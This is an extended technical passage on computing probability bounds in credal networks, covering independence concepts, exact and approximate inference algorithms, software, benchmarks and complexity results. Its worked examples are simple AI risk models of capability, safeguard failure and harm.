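In a larger network, the irrelevant natural extension requires every variable's probabilities, given the values of all its non-descendants, to stay in the credal set for its parents' values. In the example, neither C nor F is a descendant of the other, so this rule applies in both directions and gives the third row, [0.35, 0.76].

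The bounds on harm are the same in the last three rows because harm requires C and F to happen together. Couso and colleagues show that strong independence, epistemic independence and irrelevance all give the same bounds on the probability of such a joint event: the product of the lower probabilities and the product of the upper ones. The choice among them therefore doesn't affect a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps, but it does affect models that calculate the probability that two things agree, or that exactly one of them happens.

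The choice between meanings of independence can also matter after an observation. In *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) construct a network of four yes/no variables in which only the observed variable's probability table is imprecise. Given the observation, the lower probability of the event they consider is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance. Of the two assumptions, only strong independence lets the analyst conclude that the event is more likely than not.

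### Which meaning suits a risk model

According to Couso and colleagues, strong independence requires each outcome to come from a random process with a fixed probability that nobody knows exactly. The processes must be independent of each other, and nothing the analyst knows may link their unknown probabilities. Two urns with fixed contents meet these conditions, and two unrelated pieces of equipment with stable failure rates might too.

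The last condition is easy to overlook. In one version of the urn problem, the seven balls of unknown colour are all the same colour, although nobody knows which. The probability of drawing a white ball and then a red one is in [0.14, 0.15], compared with [0.06, 0.35] under strong independence. The bounds can also narrow when the probabilities come from experts. Suppose one expert gives 0.2 for C and 0.4 for F, and another gives 0.6 and 0.1. If the analyst allows only these two pairs and their mixtures, the bounds on harm shrink from [0.001, 0.048] to [0.003, 0.016].

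De Cooman and colleagues object that strong independence assumes a true distribution, which may not exist when the intervals express an expert's beliefs. An expert who says that news about capability would not change her view of the safeguards is making a judgement of irrelevance, without claiming that some correct pair of probabilities exists and that they multiply. Imposing strong independence on her judgement could produce firmer conclusions than she would accept.

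Walley, Couso and Moral, who devised the urn examples, also disagreed on this point. Walley expected the epistemic concepts to be the most widely applicable when there is no underlying random mechanism, while Couso and Moral thought causally unrelated physical processes were enough for strong independence. Cozman defends strong independence differently, deriving it from epistemic independence and a stricter form of the Markov condition. He also points out that, under epistemic independence, an analyst who later learns more about one variable cannot always update its interval without affecting the others. Epistemic independence can also make the joint sets unwieldy. For a chain of four yes/no variables with seven intervals, the strong extension has 128 extreme points, but Cozman reports more than six million under epistemic independence.

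In the four-node example, the interval for C represents evaluators' beliefs about an existing model. Irrelevance is therefore the more accurate reading of the missing arrow between C and F, unless the analyst has reason to think that capability and safeguard failure come from separate mechanisms. The analyst can still use the simpler strong extension to calculate the probability of harm, because both readings give the same bounds. When the readings give different bounds and the inputs are opinions, the wider interval is easier to defend.

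### When a missing arrow is wrong

Choosing irrelevance does not protect the analyst against a wrongly omitted arrow. Suppose the true values of P(C) and P(F) are 0.6 and 0.4, and safeguards fail two-thirds of the time on capable models and never on others. If the probability of harm when they fail is 0.2, the overall probability of harm is 0.08. This is well above the upper bound of 0.048, even though every input in the original table is inside its interval. De Bock describes irrelevance as a kind of "almost" independence, but the width of the intervals determines how much dependence it allows, and it allows none if all the inputs are exact. It excludes this example because 2/3 is outside [0.1, 0.4].

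The error is much larger when the probabilities are small. Ferson and colleagues give an example with intervals of [0.0015, 0.0025] and [0.00025, 0.00035] for two events. The upper probability that both happen is 0.000000875 if they are independent and 0.00035, 400 times as high, if nothing is known about their dependence. The upper probability that at least one happens is about 0.00285 in both cases. Assuming independence therefore has the greatest effect when several unlikely failures must coincide, as in a system with multiple layers of protection.

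Many AI safety plans rely on layered safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail, and argues that the value of combining techniques depends on how correlated their failures are. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would provide no more protection than using one. Suppose a model has three safeguards, each with a failure probability of exactly 0.1. The probability that all three fail is 0.001 if their failures are independent, but it could be as high as 0.1 if they share a weakness.

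Widening the intervals is a poor way to account for dependence between safeguards. If each of three safeguards has a failure probability in [0.05, 0.2], the upper bound under independence is 0.008, still far below 0.1. To reach 0.1, each interval would have to extend to about 0.46, which nobody believes of any single safeguard. Bounds calculated under independence look cautious because they are based on intervals, but they omit the main source of risk, which is that safeguards can fail together. Engineers have the same problem with equipment. Ferson and colleagues cite a handbook on fault trees (diagrams that break a system failure into component failures), according to which failures with a common cause often dominate random hardware failures.

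A better remedy is to draw the arrow and ask for the probability of F separately for capable and incapable models. If the answer for capable models is [0.2, 0.6], the bounds on harm become [0.002, 0.072]. An expert who cannot give these separate probabilities may still be able to estimate how often safeguards fail overall, and the Fréchet bounds use that estimate. Drawing the arrow and leaving both rows vacuous would discard it and raise the upper bound on harm from 0.08 to 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.12.

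## Algorithms that compute the bounds

Computing the bounds on harm in the four-node example took only two multiplications, because raising any of the three inputs makes harm more likely. In other networks, raising an input can push the answer up or down depending on the other inputs, and an observation such as a flag from the evaluation turns the answer into a ratio. These cases need an algorithm, and the ones here assume strong independence and separately specified networks.

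### The optimisation problem

Suppose an analyst has observed some evidence e and wants bounds on the probability of an event q. Picking one distribution from every local credal set gives an ordinary Bayesian network, in which

P(q | e) = P(q and e) / P(e).

The numerator and denominator are sums of products of table entries. The bounds are the smallest and largest values of their ratio over all possible picks. Mauá and Cozman exclude any pick that gives the evidence zero probability, because the ratio is then undefined.

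In the example, the probability that the model is capable (C) after the evaluation has flagged it (E) is

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E | not C)].

The three probabilities on the right can each move within their own interval.

Mauá and Cozman prove that the smallest and largest values given evidence occur at a combination of local extreme points, as they do without evidence. The earlier argument needs one extra step. When a single probability x varies, the numerator and the denominator are both straight-line functions of x, so the ratio has the form (a + bx) / (c + dx). Its slope is (bc − ad) / (c + dx)², which has the same sign everywhere, so the smallest and largest values are still at the ends of the interval. By the same argument, each row of a variable with three or more values can be moved to one of its extreme points.

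This makes the search finite, but it can still be very long. The better endpoint for one probability may depend on the values chosen for the others, so an analyst cannot always choose them one at a time. Evaluating each combination also requires a sum whose number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Trying every combination

Enumeration runs an ordinary Bayesian network calculation for every combination of extreme points and keeps the lowest and highest results.

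Pruning the graph first helps. Cozman's steps are to remove unobserved nodes that have no observed or queried descendants, cut the arrows that leave observed nodes, and drop whatever is no longer connected to the query. For P(C | E), this removes H and then F, leaving three of the five intervals and eight combinations instead of 32.

Pruning does not make enumeration feasible in a large network. If twenty yes/no variables have eighty intervals between them, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations of endpoints, or about 10²⁴. A computer that checked a billion a second would take 38 million years.

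An analyst can also run the search with software for ordinary Bayesian networks. In a 2008 tutorial with Cassio de Campos, Cozman describes a transformation that gives each imprecise node an extra parent. Each value of this parent selects one of the node's extreme tables, and all the values are equally likely. For a question without evidence, such as the upper probability of harm, the program searches for the most probable setting of the extra parents given that harm occurs. That setting identifies the tables that make harm most likely, but finding it is still hard.

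### Passing intervals between nodes

The 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998, computes exact bounds quickly when every variable has two values and the graph is a polytree, meaning that at most one path connects any two nodes. The four-node example meets both conditions.

The algorithm adapts a standard method for Bayesian networks in which each node sends its neighbours messages about the evidence on its side of the graph. A parent sends each child an interval for the parent's own probability, given the evidence on the parent's side. A child sends each parent an interval for the probability of the evidence on the child's side if the parent is true, divided by its probability if the parent is false. After a flag, the calculation for the example runs as follows.

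1. E sends C a ratio. The lowest possible value is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the highest is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.
2. H sends C a ratio of exactly 1, because nobody has observed whether harm occurs.
3. C combines these ratios with its own interval, [0.2, 0.6]. In odds, this interval runs from 0.25 to 1.5. Multiplying the low end by 2.33 and the high end by 9 gives odds from 0.583 to 13.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.368 and 0.931.
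4. C sends H the interval [0.368, 0.931], and F sends H its unchanged interval, [0.1, 0.4].
5. H multiplies the low ends, 0.368 × 0.1 × 0.05, to get 0.0018, and the high ends, 0.931 × 0.4 × 0.2, to get 0.0745.

After the flag, the probability that the model is capable is in [0.368, 0.931], and the bounds on the probability of serious harm rise from [0.001, 0.048] to [0.0018, 0.0745]. An analyst who used the midpoint of every interval would get 0.727 for capability and 0.023 for serious harm.

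This works only if the network meets both conditions. With two values, a message is a single number, so the algorithm only has to pass on the smallest and largest possible messages. With three values, a message is a point in a plane, and the set of possible messages can gain more and more corners as it moves through the network. In a polytree, the messages that reach a node depend on separate tables, so all of them can be at their extremes at once. If there were an arrow from C to F, the messages from C and F to H would both depend on P(C), and combining their extremes might require P(C) to be 0.2 and 0.6 at the same time.

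Loopy 2U ignores the second condition and repeats the messages until they stop changing. In *Generalized Loopy 2U*, Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues extended it to variables with more than two values by proving that any credal network can be rewritten using only yes/no variables. These methods are often reasonably accurate, but the resulting interval may be too narrow.

### Eliminating variables and pruning

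Variable elimination works on any graph. In a Bayesian network, it removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies together all the tables that include that variable and then sums over the variable's values, which leaves a new table without it. A bad order of removal creates very large tables.

In a credal network, each table becomes a set of tables, one for each combination of extreme points used so far. These sets would soon hold as many tables as there are combinations in enumeration, so the algorithm discards tables that cannot lead to the best answer. To do this, it stores pairs of functions. The first function tracks the probability that the evidence occurs and the queried event does not, and the second tracks the probability that both occur. When computing the upper probability, the algorithm can discard a pair if another pair's first function is no larger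 and its second is no smaller.

For the upper probability of C after a flag, the calculation can start with the two ends of the interval for C. They give the pairs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), where the first number is the probability that C is false. The second pair is better on both counts, so the algorithm drops the first. Bringing in the evaluation multiplies the first number by 0.1 or 0.3 and the second by 0.7 or 0.9. Of the four resulting pairs, (0.04, 0.54) is better than or equal to the others on both counts. The upper probability is

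0.54 / (0.04 + 0.54) = 0.931,

the same as from 2U. For the lower probability, the comparisons are reversed.

Pruning is less effective when some pairs are better on one count and worse on the other, since the algorithm must keep them all. In the worst case the sets still grow exponentially, though Mauá and Cozman report that they usually stay small enough for current computers. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) describes another exact version, which relies on the rows varying separately. Its tests suggest it is viable for small and medium-sized networks, especially polytrees.

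*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) extended variable elimination to give approximate answers as well. The approximate version also discards pairs that are only slightly better than their rivals on one count, and keeps the final error below a limit the analyst chooses. On suitable networks its running time grows only polynomially, but in practice it takes about as long as the exact version.

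### Multilinear programming

The methods described so far need a list of extreme points. If experts have given constraints, such as "misuse is at least twice as likely as accident", converting these into extreme points can produce an exponentially long list. Multilinear programming uses the constraints directly. It treats every entry in every table as an unknown and gives the problem to a numerical solver. "Multilinear" means that the formulas multiply different unknowns together but never multiply an unknown by itself.

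A ratio does not fit this form, so the method adds an unknown t that equals 1 / P(e). For the capable model after a flag, the problem becomes:

maximise t × P(C) × P(E | C)

subject to t × [P(C) × P(E | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E | not C)] = 1,

with each probability inside its interval. At the solution, P(E) is 0.58, t is about 1.72, and the maximum is again 0.931. In larger networks, variable elimination first breaks the long sums into many short equations.

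The solver usually works by branch and bound. It divides the range of possible inputs into regions and calculates an upper limit on the value at any point in each region. If this limit is below the best value found so far, the solver discards the region. Otherwise, it divides the region further. If the solver stops early, it still gives the best value it has found and a limit on how much better the answer could be. However, few solvers can handle these problems, numerical errors are common, and Cozman puts the practical limit at a few dozen variables.

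A variant uses the fact that the optimum is at a corner. It gives each extreme point a switch b that is either 0 or 1, which leaves products of a switch and an ordinary unknown r between 0 and 1. The program can replace each product b × r with a new unknown u that satisfies

0 ≤ u ≤ b and r − 1 + b ≤ u ≤ r.

If b is 0, these constraints force u to be 0, and if b is 1, they force u to equal r. The problem is then linear apart from the switches, so standard integer programming software can solve it. Mauá and Cozman consider the idea useful but say it has not outperformed the specialised algorithms in tests.

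### Freeing one table at a time

Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*, replace the multilinear problem with a series of linear programs, which standard software solves quickly. Their method, ApproxLP, starts with any allowed distribution in every row. It then frees one variable's table and fixes all the others. The unknowns no longer multiply each other, so a linear program can find the best values for the free table. ApproxLP keeps these values, moves to the next variable, and continues until no change to a single variable's table improves the answer.

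This method finds the correct upper bound on the probability of harm after a flag from any starting point. Raising P(C), P(F), P(E | C) or P(H | C, F), or lowering P(E | not C), never reduces that probability, so each row moves to the correct end of its interval when it is updated.

For other questions, the search can stop at a wrong answer. Suppose the intervals for C and F were both [0.2, 0.9], and the analyst wanted the upper probability that C and F have the same value. If both probabilities start at 0.2, the probability of a match is 0.68. Raising only one of them to 0.9 reduces it to 0.26, so the search stops. The correct answer is 0.82, with both at 0.9. A search that starts from the midpoints happens to find it. Implementations therefore restart the search from several random points, which makes a wrong answer less likely but still possible.

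### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Every value that ApproxLP computes comes from a Bayesian network allowed by the inputs. Its upper bound is therefore attainable, but there may be a worse case that the search did not find. ApproxLP thus gives an inner approximation, an interval that lies inside the exact one and may be too narrow. An outer approximation contains the exact interval and may be too wide.

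Establishing a safety claim requires an outer approximation. Suppose a developer says that the probability of serious harm after a flag is at most 0.1. An outer upper bound of 0.09 establishes this if the intervals and the graph are right, but an inner upper bound of 0.07 doesn't, because the search may have missed a combination that gives 0.12. An inner approximation can still refute a claim. If the developer had said at most 0.05, a single allowed network with a probability of 0.0745 would be a counterexample.

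Outer bounds are easy to compute if they can be wide. The probability that harm and a flag both occur is at most 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.0432, and the probability of a flag is at least 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives a valid upper bound of 0.196 on the probability of harm after a flag, but this is more than two and a half times the exact value. The bound is loose because the calculation uses 0.6 for P(C) in the numerator and 0.2 in the denominator.

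Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, allow the same kind of inconsistency in a more controlled way. They convert the network into a circuit of additions and multiplications that calculates the probability of an event. One row of a probability table can appear at several places in the circuit, and an exact answer would require every copy to have the same values. Their method drops this requirement, so it can find the maximum in one pass through the circuit by choosing the best values for each copy separately. Every consistent choice is still allowed, so the result is never below the exact upper probability.

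Their example is a fictional rule that gives patients an expensive treatment only when their symptoms and test result agree. At most 10% of patients have a severe strain of the disease. Of these, half test positive and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. Symptoms and test results are independent within a strain, so they disagree in half of severe cases whatever the symptom rate. The highest probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The circuit gives 0.07 because it can use a symptom rate of 40% for patients who test positive and 80% for those who test negative.

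Wijk and colleagues prove that the relaxation has the same effect as adding arrows until every node depends on all the nodes before it, and copying the old intervals into the new rows. The bounds therefore depend on the order of the nodes. For the probability that C and F have the same value in the original example, the upper bound is 0.80 with C first and 0.78 with F first, while the exact value is 0.74. Every order gives a valid upper bound, so one can try several and keep the lowest.

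### Belief functions in chains

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) tested another way to compute outer bounds in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*. A belief function comes from dividing a total mass of 1 among sets of values as well as single values. For the interval [0.2, 0.6] on C, a mass of 0.2 goes to "capable", 0.4 goes to "not capable", and the remaining 0.4 goes to the set containing both, because the interval doesn't determine how to divide it.

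The next variable in the chain gets its lower probability by multiplying each mass by the lower conditional probabilities of all the values in its set. For the probability of a flag, this gives

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.208.

The exact calculation uses the smaller of 0.7 and 0.1 in the last bracket instead of their product, and gives 0.22. A product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them, so the method's lower bound here is too low, which is the safe direction. A similar calculation gives an upper probability of 0.672, compared with an exact value of 0.66.

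Sangalli and colleagues prove that the bounds are always conservative for a standard way of assigning the masses. With other assignments that fit the same intervals, the bounds can be too narrow. In one of their examples, the method gives a lower bound of 0.54 when the true lower probability is 0.52. The standard version is fast, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the chain and the cube of the number of values per variable.

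The drawback of this method is that its intervals are too wide. In simulations with random intervals, a single step produced intervals 19% wider than the exact ones for variables with two values and 60% wider for variables with eight. Choosing the masses to suit each question reduced the 60% to 32%. In long chains of yes/no variables, the excess levelled off at about 40%. In a worked example with an urn of four colours and a biased coin for each colour, the exact lower probability of heads was 0.328, and the two versions of the method gave 0.253 and 0.286.

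Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful, though chains of yes/no variables are among the exceptions. They tested the method on chains because exact bounds are easy to calculate there, which also means the method has no practical use there. Whether its intervals would stay reasonably tight on more complicated graphs is an open question.

### Software

*CREMA* (Huber, Cabañas and colleagues, 2020) introduces a Java library of the same name and describes it as the most advanced tool for credal networks so far. The library offers exact variable elimination for small or sparse networks and approximate methods for large or dense ones. According to the user guide's *Credal Inference* page, the exact method returns extreme points and ApproxLP returns intervals. The library originated at IDSIA, a Swiss institute whose installation instructions list version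 0.2.1. Credici, a related Java library, applies the same algorithms to causal questions.

Cozman also lists OpenCossan, a Matlab package for risk analysis with approximate inference. The Python library pyAgrum can turn an ordinary Bayesian network into a credal one by widening its probabilities into intervals, and offers loopy 2U and random sampling. Its documentation page, *Credal Network*, warns against one function because it enlarges the original credal sets and causes "huge imprecision". Sampling can make the bounds too narrow, since it can miss the worst case.

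### Measured accuracy and running times

*CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) provides 378 random credal networks with exact answers, so researchers can compare algorithms on the same problems. The networks are small, with at most ten nodes and two or three values per variable. In the paper's own test, ApproxLP ran 32 times as fast as exact variable elimination, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.0058.

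They also tried variable elimination with a cap on the number of extreme points. Whenever a set exceeds the cap, the program replaces the two closest points with their midpoint, which makes the result an inner approximation. With a cap of ten, the error was 0.0011 and the program ran 87 times as fast as the exact method. With a cap of five, the error was 0.0045 and it ran 147 times as fast. Both versions were faster and more accurate than ApproxLP on these networks.

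Wijk and colleagues used CREPO to test their circuit method. The table shows their averages for 768 questions that the exact method could answer. The times exclude building the circuits, which took 6 milliseconds for one order and 618 for thirty.

| Method | Type of bound | Average difference from exact upper probability | Average time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact variable elimination | exact | 0 | 626 |
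| ApproxLP | inner | −0.0523 | 384 |
| Local search starting from the circuit's solution | inner | −0.0432 | 46 |
| Circuit, one order | outer | +0.0018 | 2 |
| Circuit, best of thirty orders | outer | +0.0015 | 209 |

The outer bounds were very close to the exact values, and using a single order took about 8 milliseconds in total. Using thirty orders was hardly more accurate than using one, and it took longer than the exact method when the time to build the circuits was included.

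The two papers report very different results for ApproxLP. Its average error in the second test is nine times its typical error in the first, and its speed advantage over the exact method falls from 32 times to less than two. The sets of questions were not identical, but neither paper explains a difference this large. Until someone repeats the comparison, an analyst who uses ApproxLP should check its results against an exact or outer method where possible.

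Average errors on random networks are also a poor guide to accuracy on rare events. An error of 0.05 may be acceptable for a probability near one half, but it exceeds the upper bound on the probability of harm before a flag, which is 0.048. Even an error of 0.0018 is as large as the lower bound after a flag. Relative error would be more informative for AI risk models with small probabilities, but neither benchmark reports it.

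On another 192 questions, the exact method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. ApproxLP's answers were on average 0.053 below the best outer bound, so the exact values lie between the two. The largest test was a network of 70 nodes combined with a decision rule. The exact method and ApproxLP both ran out of memory on this network, even without the rule. Building the circuit took 287 seconds, and the outer bound then took 4 seconds. The local search took another 429 seconds to find an inner bound, which was on average 0.09 below the outer bound.

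## How hard exact bounds are to compute, and when they are easy

An exact algorithm can finish in a fraction of a second on one credal network and run out of memory on another of similar size. Complexity theory explains much of this difference. It classifies problems by how fast the work grows with input size in the worst case, so its results describe families of networks and do not predict the running time for any particular one.

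### Search, counting and oracles

A problem is polynomial, or in the class P, if some algorithm always solves it in fewer steps than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. Adding a variable to a large network then adds relatively little work. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, each added variable doubles the work.

The complexity classes below contain yes/no questions, such as whether the upper probability of harm exceeds 0.05. This restriction matters little, as Mauá and Cozman point out, because an analyst can find the bound itself by asking a series of such questions, each of which halves the remaining range. Twenty questions are enough to find it to within one in a million.

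NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Checking a proposed split takes only addition, but forty numbers allow about 550 billion splits. Nobody knows a method that always avoids a long search. Most researchers believe no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved this.

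PP is a class of counting problems in which the task is to decide whether more than half of a set of possibilities have some property. One example is deciding whether more than half of the ways to assign true or false to a logical formula's variables make the formula true. Finding one such assignment is not enough to settle this. PP contains NP, but whether it is strictly larger is unknown. Computing a probability in a Bayesian network is a counting problem because it requires adding up the weights of all the joint outcomes in which an event occurs.

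An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a given type in one step. The class NP^PP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check quickly with an oracle for PP. Bounds in a credal network fit this description because a proposed solution picks one extreme point for every row, and checking it means computing a probability in the resulting Bayesian network.

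A problem is "hard" for a class of problems if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is "complete", which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

### Results by type of network

The amount of computation an ordinary Bayesian network needs depends mainly on its treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. The treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest table that variable elimination has to build when it removes variables in the best order. In the four-node example, C, F and H have to appear in one table, so the treewidth is 2. With yes/no variables, the largest table has 32 entries at a treewidth of 4 and about two billion at a treewidth of 30.

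Inference in Bayesian networks is generally easy only when treewidth is small. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed that no algorithm can perform inference in polynomial time on all Bayesian networks of unbounded treewidth, assuming that a standard problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case.

Exact bounds in credal networks can be hard to compute even when the treewidth is small. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) proved several of the results in the table and collected most of the others. A tree here is a polytree in which no node has more than one parent.

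| Graph shape | Values per variable | Type of independence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with exact probabilities | any number | ordinary | PP-complete |
| Limited treewidth, with exact probabilities | any number | ordinary | polynomial |
| Any | two or more | strong | NP^PP-complete |
| Any | two or more | epistemic irrelevance | NP^PP-hard |
| Limited treewidth | any number | strong | NP-complete |
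| Limited treewidth | limited number | strong | NP-complete, but polynomial to approximate |
| Polytree | two | strong | polynomial |
| Polytree | two | epistemic irrelevance | unknown in 2014 |
| Polytree | up to three | either | NP-hard |
| Tree | two, except for one variable with three | strong | NP-hard |
| Tree | any number | epistemic irrelevance | polynomial |
| Tree without evidence | any number | either | polynomial |

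The 2U algorithm computes exact bounds in polynomial time for polytrees whose variables are all yes/no. Allowing a single three-valued variable makes the problem NP-hard, even on a tree and even if that variable's own probabilities are exact.

Exact bounds on trees are easier to compute under epistemic irrelevance than under strong independence, because an algorithm can choose the worst distribution for each variable separately in every situation that might precede it. Strong independence requires one choice per row of a probability table that applies in all those situations, so distant parts of the calculation depend on each other. The bounds under irrelevance always contain those under strong independence, so an analyst who wants bounds under strong independence for a large tree can at least compute an outer interval quickly.

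A hidden Markov model is a common kind of tree in which a hidden state changes step by step and each step produces a noisy reading. Mauá and colleagues proved that the bounds on the latest state, given the readings so far, are the same under both assumptions, so either way they can be computed in polynomial time. A model that uses a series of unreliable alerts to track whether a system has been compromised could take this form.

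The approximate version of variable elimination runs in polynomial time when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited. De Campos and Cozman (2005) proved in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* that without a limit on the number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a maximum error, even on polytrees, unless P equals NP.

### Why choosing endpoints is a search

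Cozman and Mauá, in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, give a short proof that computing bounds is NP^PP-hard. The proof starts from E-MAJSAT, which is known to be NP^PP-complete. In E-MAJSAT, the variables of a logical formula are split into two groups, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second.

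Take the formula

(A or X) and (not A or X or Y),

with A in the first group and X and Y in the second. If A is true, the formula reduces to "X or Y", which holds in three of the four cases. If A is false, it reduces to X, which holds in two of the four. The answer is therefore yes, because of the setting where A is true.

This becomes a credal network if A has the vacuous interval [0, 1], X and Y each have probability exactly 1/2, and added nodes compute the "and" and "or" operations. The upper probability of the formula occurs at an extreme point, where A is either certainly true or certainly false. These two choices give 0.75 and 0.5, the same proportions as before. The upper probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

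With thirty unknowns in the first group, the network has thirty vacuous intervals and about a billion combinations of endpoints, one for each setting of those unknowns. An algorithm that always found upper probabilities quickly would therefore also solve E-MAJSAT and every other problem in NP^PP quickly. Mauá and colleagues showed that the problem is just as hard when every probability in the tables is strictly positive.

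The formula contains both A and its negation, so raising the probability of A makes one part of the formula more likely to be true and the other less likely. Many risk models have no such conflict.

### Two runs for AND/OR models

Suppose a risk model starts from independent basic events, each with a probability interval, and combines them only with AND and OR. An AND event occurs if all its parents occur, and an OR event occurs if at least one does. If nobody has observed any of the events, the exact bounds on the top event's probability take only two ordinary probability calculations, one with every input at its lower end and one with every input at its upper end.

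The proof is short. Let f be the probability of the top event and pᵢ the probability of basic event i.

1. Splitting on whether event i happens gives f = pᵢ × aᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × bᵢ. Here aᵢ is the probability of the top event if i happens, and bᵢ is its probability if i does not. Neither depends on pᵢ.
2. Making event i happen can turn AND and OR nodes on but never off. In every state of the other events, if the top event happens without i, it also happens with i. Therefore aᵢ ≥ bᵢ, and f never falls when pᵢ rises.
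3. Start from any allowed inputs and raise them one at a time to their upper ends. Since f never falls along the way, no allowed inputs give a higher value than the upper ends do. Lowering them one at a time proves the same for the lower bound.

For example, suppose an attacker gets useful help if the model is capable (C) and either its safeguards fail (F) or someone steals its weights (T). The intervals for C and F are the usual [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4], and the interval for T is [0.01, 0.1]. The two runs give

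lower bound: 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0218

upper bound: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.276.

The result holds even if one basic event feeds several branches, as C would if the model listed the two routes separately. The proof assumes that all the probabilities can be at the upper ends of their intervals at once, which is guaranteed when the intervals are specified separately. If the inputs are linked, the two runs still give valid outer bounds. The result also holds under epistemic irrelevance, because the worst value for the next event is its upper end whatever has already happened.

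The argument extends to yes/no networks with ordinary probability tables. For the upper bound, it requires that changing a parent from false to true never lowers the node's probability in any node's table of upper ends. For the lower bound, the same must hold in the tables of lower ends. The table for H in the four-node example meets this condition, since harm is possible only when C and F both hold. If raising an input always reduces the risk, as with the probability that a monitor catches an attack, the upper bound uses that input's lower end and the lower bound uses its upper end.

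These checks are quick, but a network can fail them and still behave as required overall, and settling such cases exactly may be much harder. In *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012), van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders studied a related property: whether higher values of the observed variables always make higher values of the output more likely. Finding a violation is NP^PP-complete in general and NP-complete for polytrees. Their approximate method found a violation in a real cancer network, where medical knowledge implied there should be none. An analyst should therefore check the tables even when the direction of every effect seems obvious.

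### Where the shortcut fails

Evidence is the most common reason that setting all the inputs to their lower ends, then all to their upper ends, fails to give the exact bounds. In the four-node example, after the evaluation flags the model, the exact bounds on the probability that it is capable are [0.368, 0.931]. Setting all the inputs to their lower ends gives 0.636 and setting them all to their upper ends gives 0.818, an interval about a third as wide as the correct one. A high false-alarm rate, P(E | not C), makes a flag weaker evidence of capability, so the lower bound combines the upper end of that rate with the lower ends of the other inputs.

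Here swapping that one input fixes the calculation. In larger networks, whether raising an input raises or lowers the answer after an observation can depend on the values of the other inputs, so no fixed swap is right. AND-only models are an exception if the evidence is that certain events did happen. Cozman and Mauá proved that the lower bound is then still a product of lower ends, and the upper bound a product of upper ends. If an attack needs eight independent steps and the first three have succeeded, the analyst multiplies the intervals for the remaining five.

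Exclusive choices cause a different problem, because their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose an attacker uses one of three routes, with probabilities of at least 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and therefore at most 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The chances of success on these routes are [0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.05, 0.1]. Multiplying the upper ends and adding the results gives 0.37, but this uses route probabilities that total 1.6. The correct upper bound is 0.28, which comes from giving the 0.3 left over after the minimums to the second route, where success is most likely. For the lower bound, the 0.3 goes to the third route, where success is least likely. This gives 0.085, compared with 0.07 from multiplying the lower ends and adding the results.

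An input can also raise the risk along one path while lowering it along another. Suppose an automatic shutdown triggers during an attack on a power grid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If it triggers, the outage causes serious harm with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. If it does not, the attack causes serious harm with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The exact bounds are

lower: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13

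upper: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Both use 0.7 for the shutdown. A run with every input at its lower end would use 0.3 and give 0.17, which is too high for a lower bound.

Only the inputs without a fixed direction need a search. In this example, the analyst can set the two harm probabilities to their worst ends and try both ends for the shutdown, which takes two runs per bound. Each additional yes/no input that needs a search doubles the number of runs. If an ordinary run takes a millisecond, ten such inputs take about a second per bound, twenty take 17 minutes and thirty take 12 days.

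### Cost for models with tens of nodes

Tests on random networks show how quickly the general problem becomes impractical. In 2011, Mauá and colleagues timed exact variable elimination on networks with a treewidth of at most four and evidence on every node without children, allowing 12 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory per problem. The tests included networks of yes/no variables with two candidate tables each and no other restriction on the graph's shape.

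| Nodes | Problems solved | Median time for solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.04 seconds |
| 20 | 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 30 | 26% | over 2 hours |

The number of candidate tables also mattered. With 16 tables per variable instead of two, the algorithm solved only 20% of the 10-node problems. Allowing a 10% error raised the share of 30-node problems it solved only from 26% to 30%.

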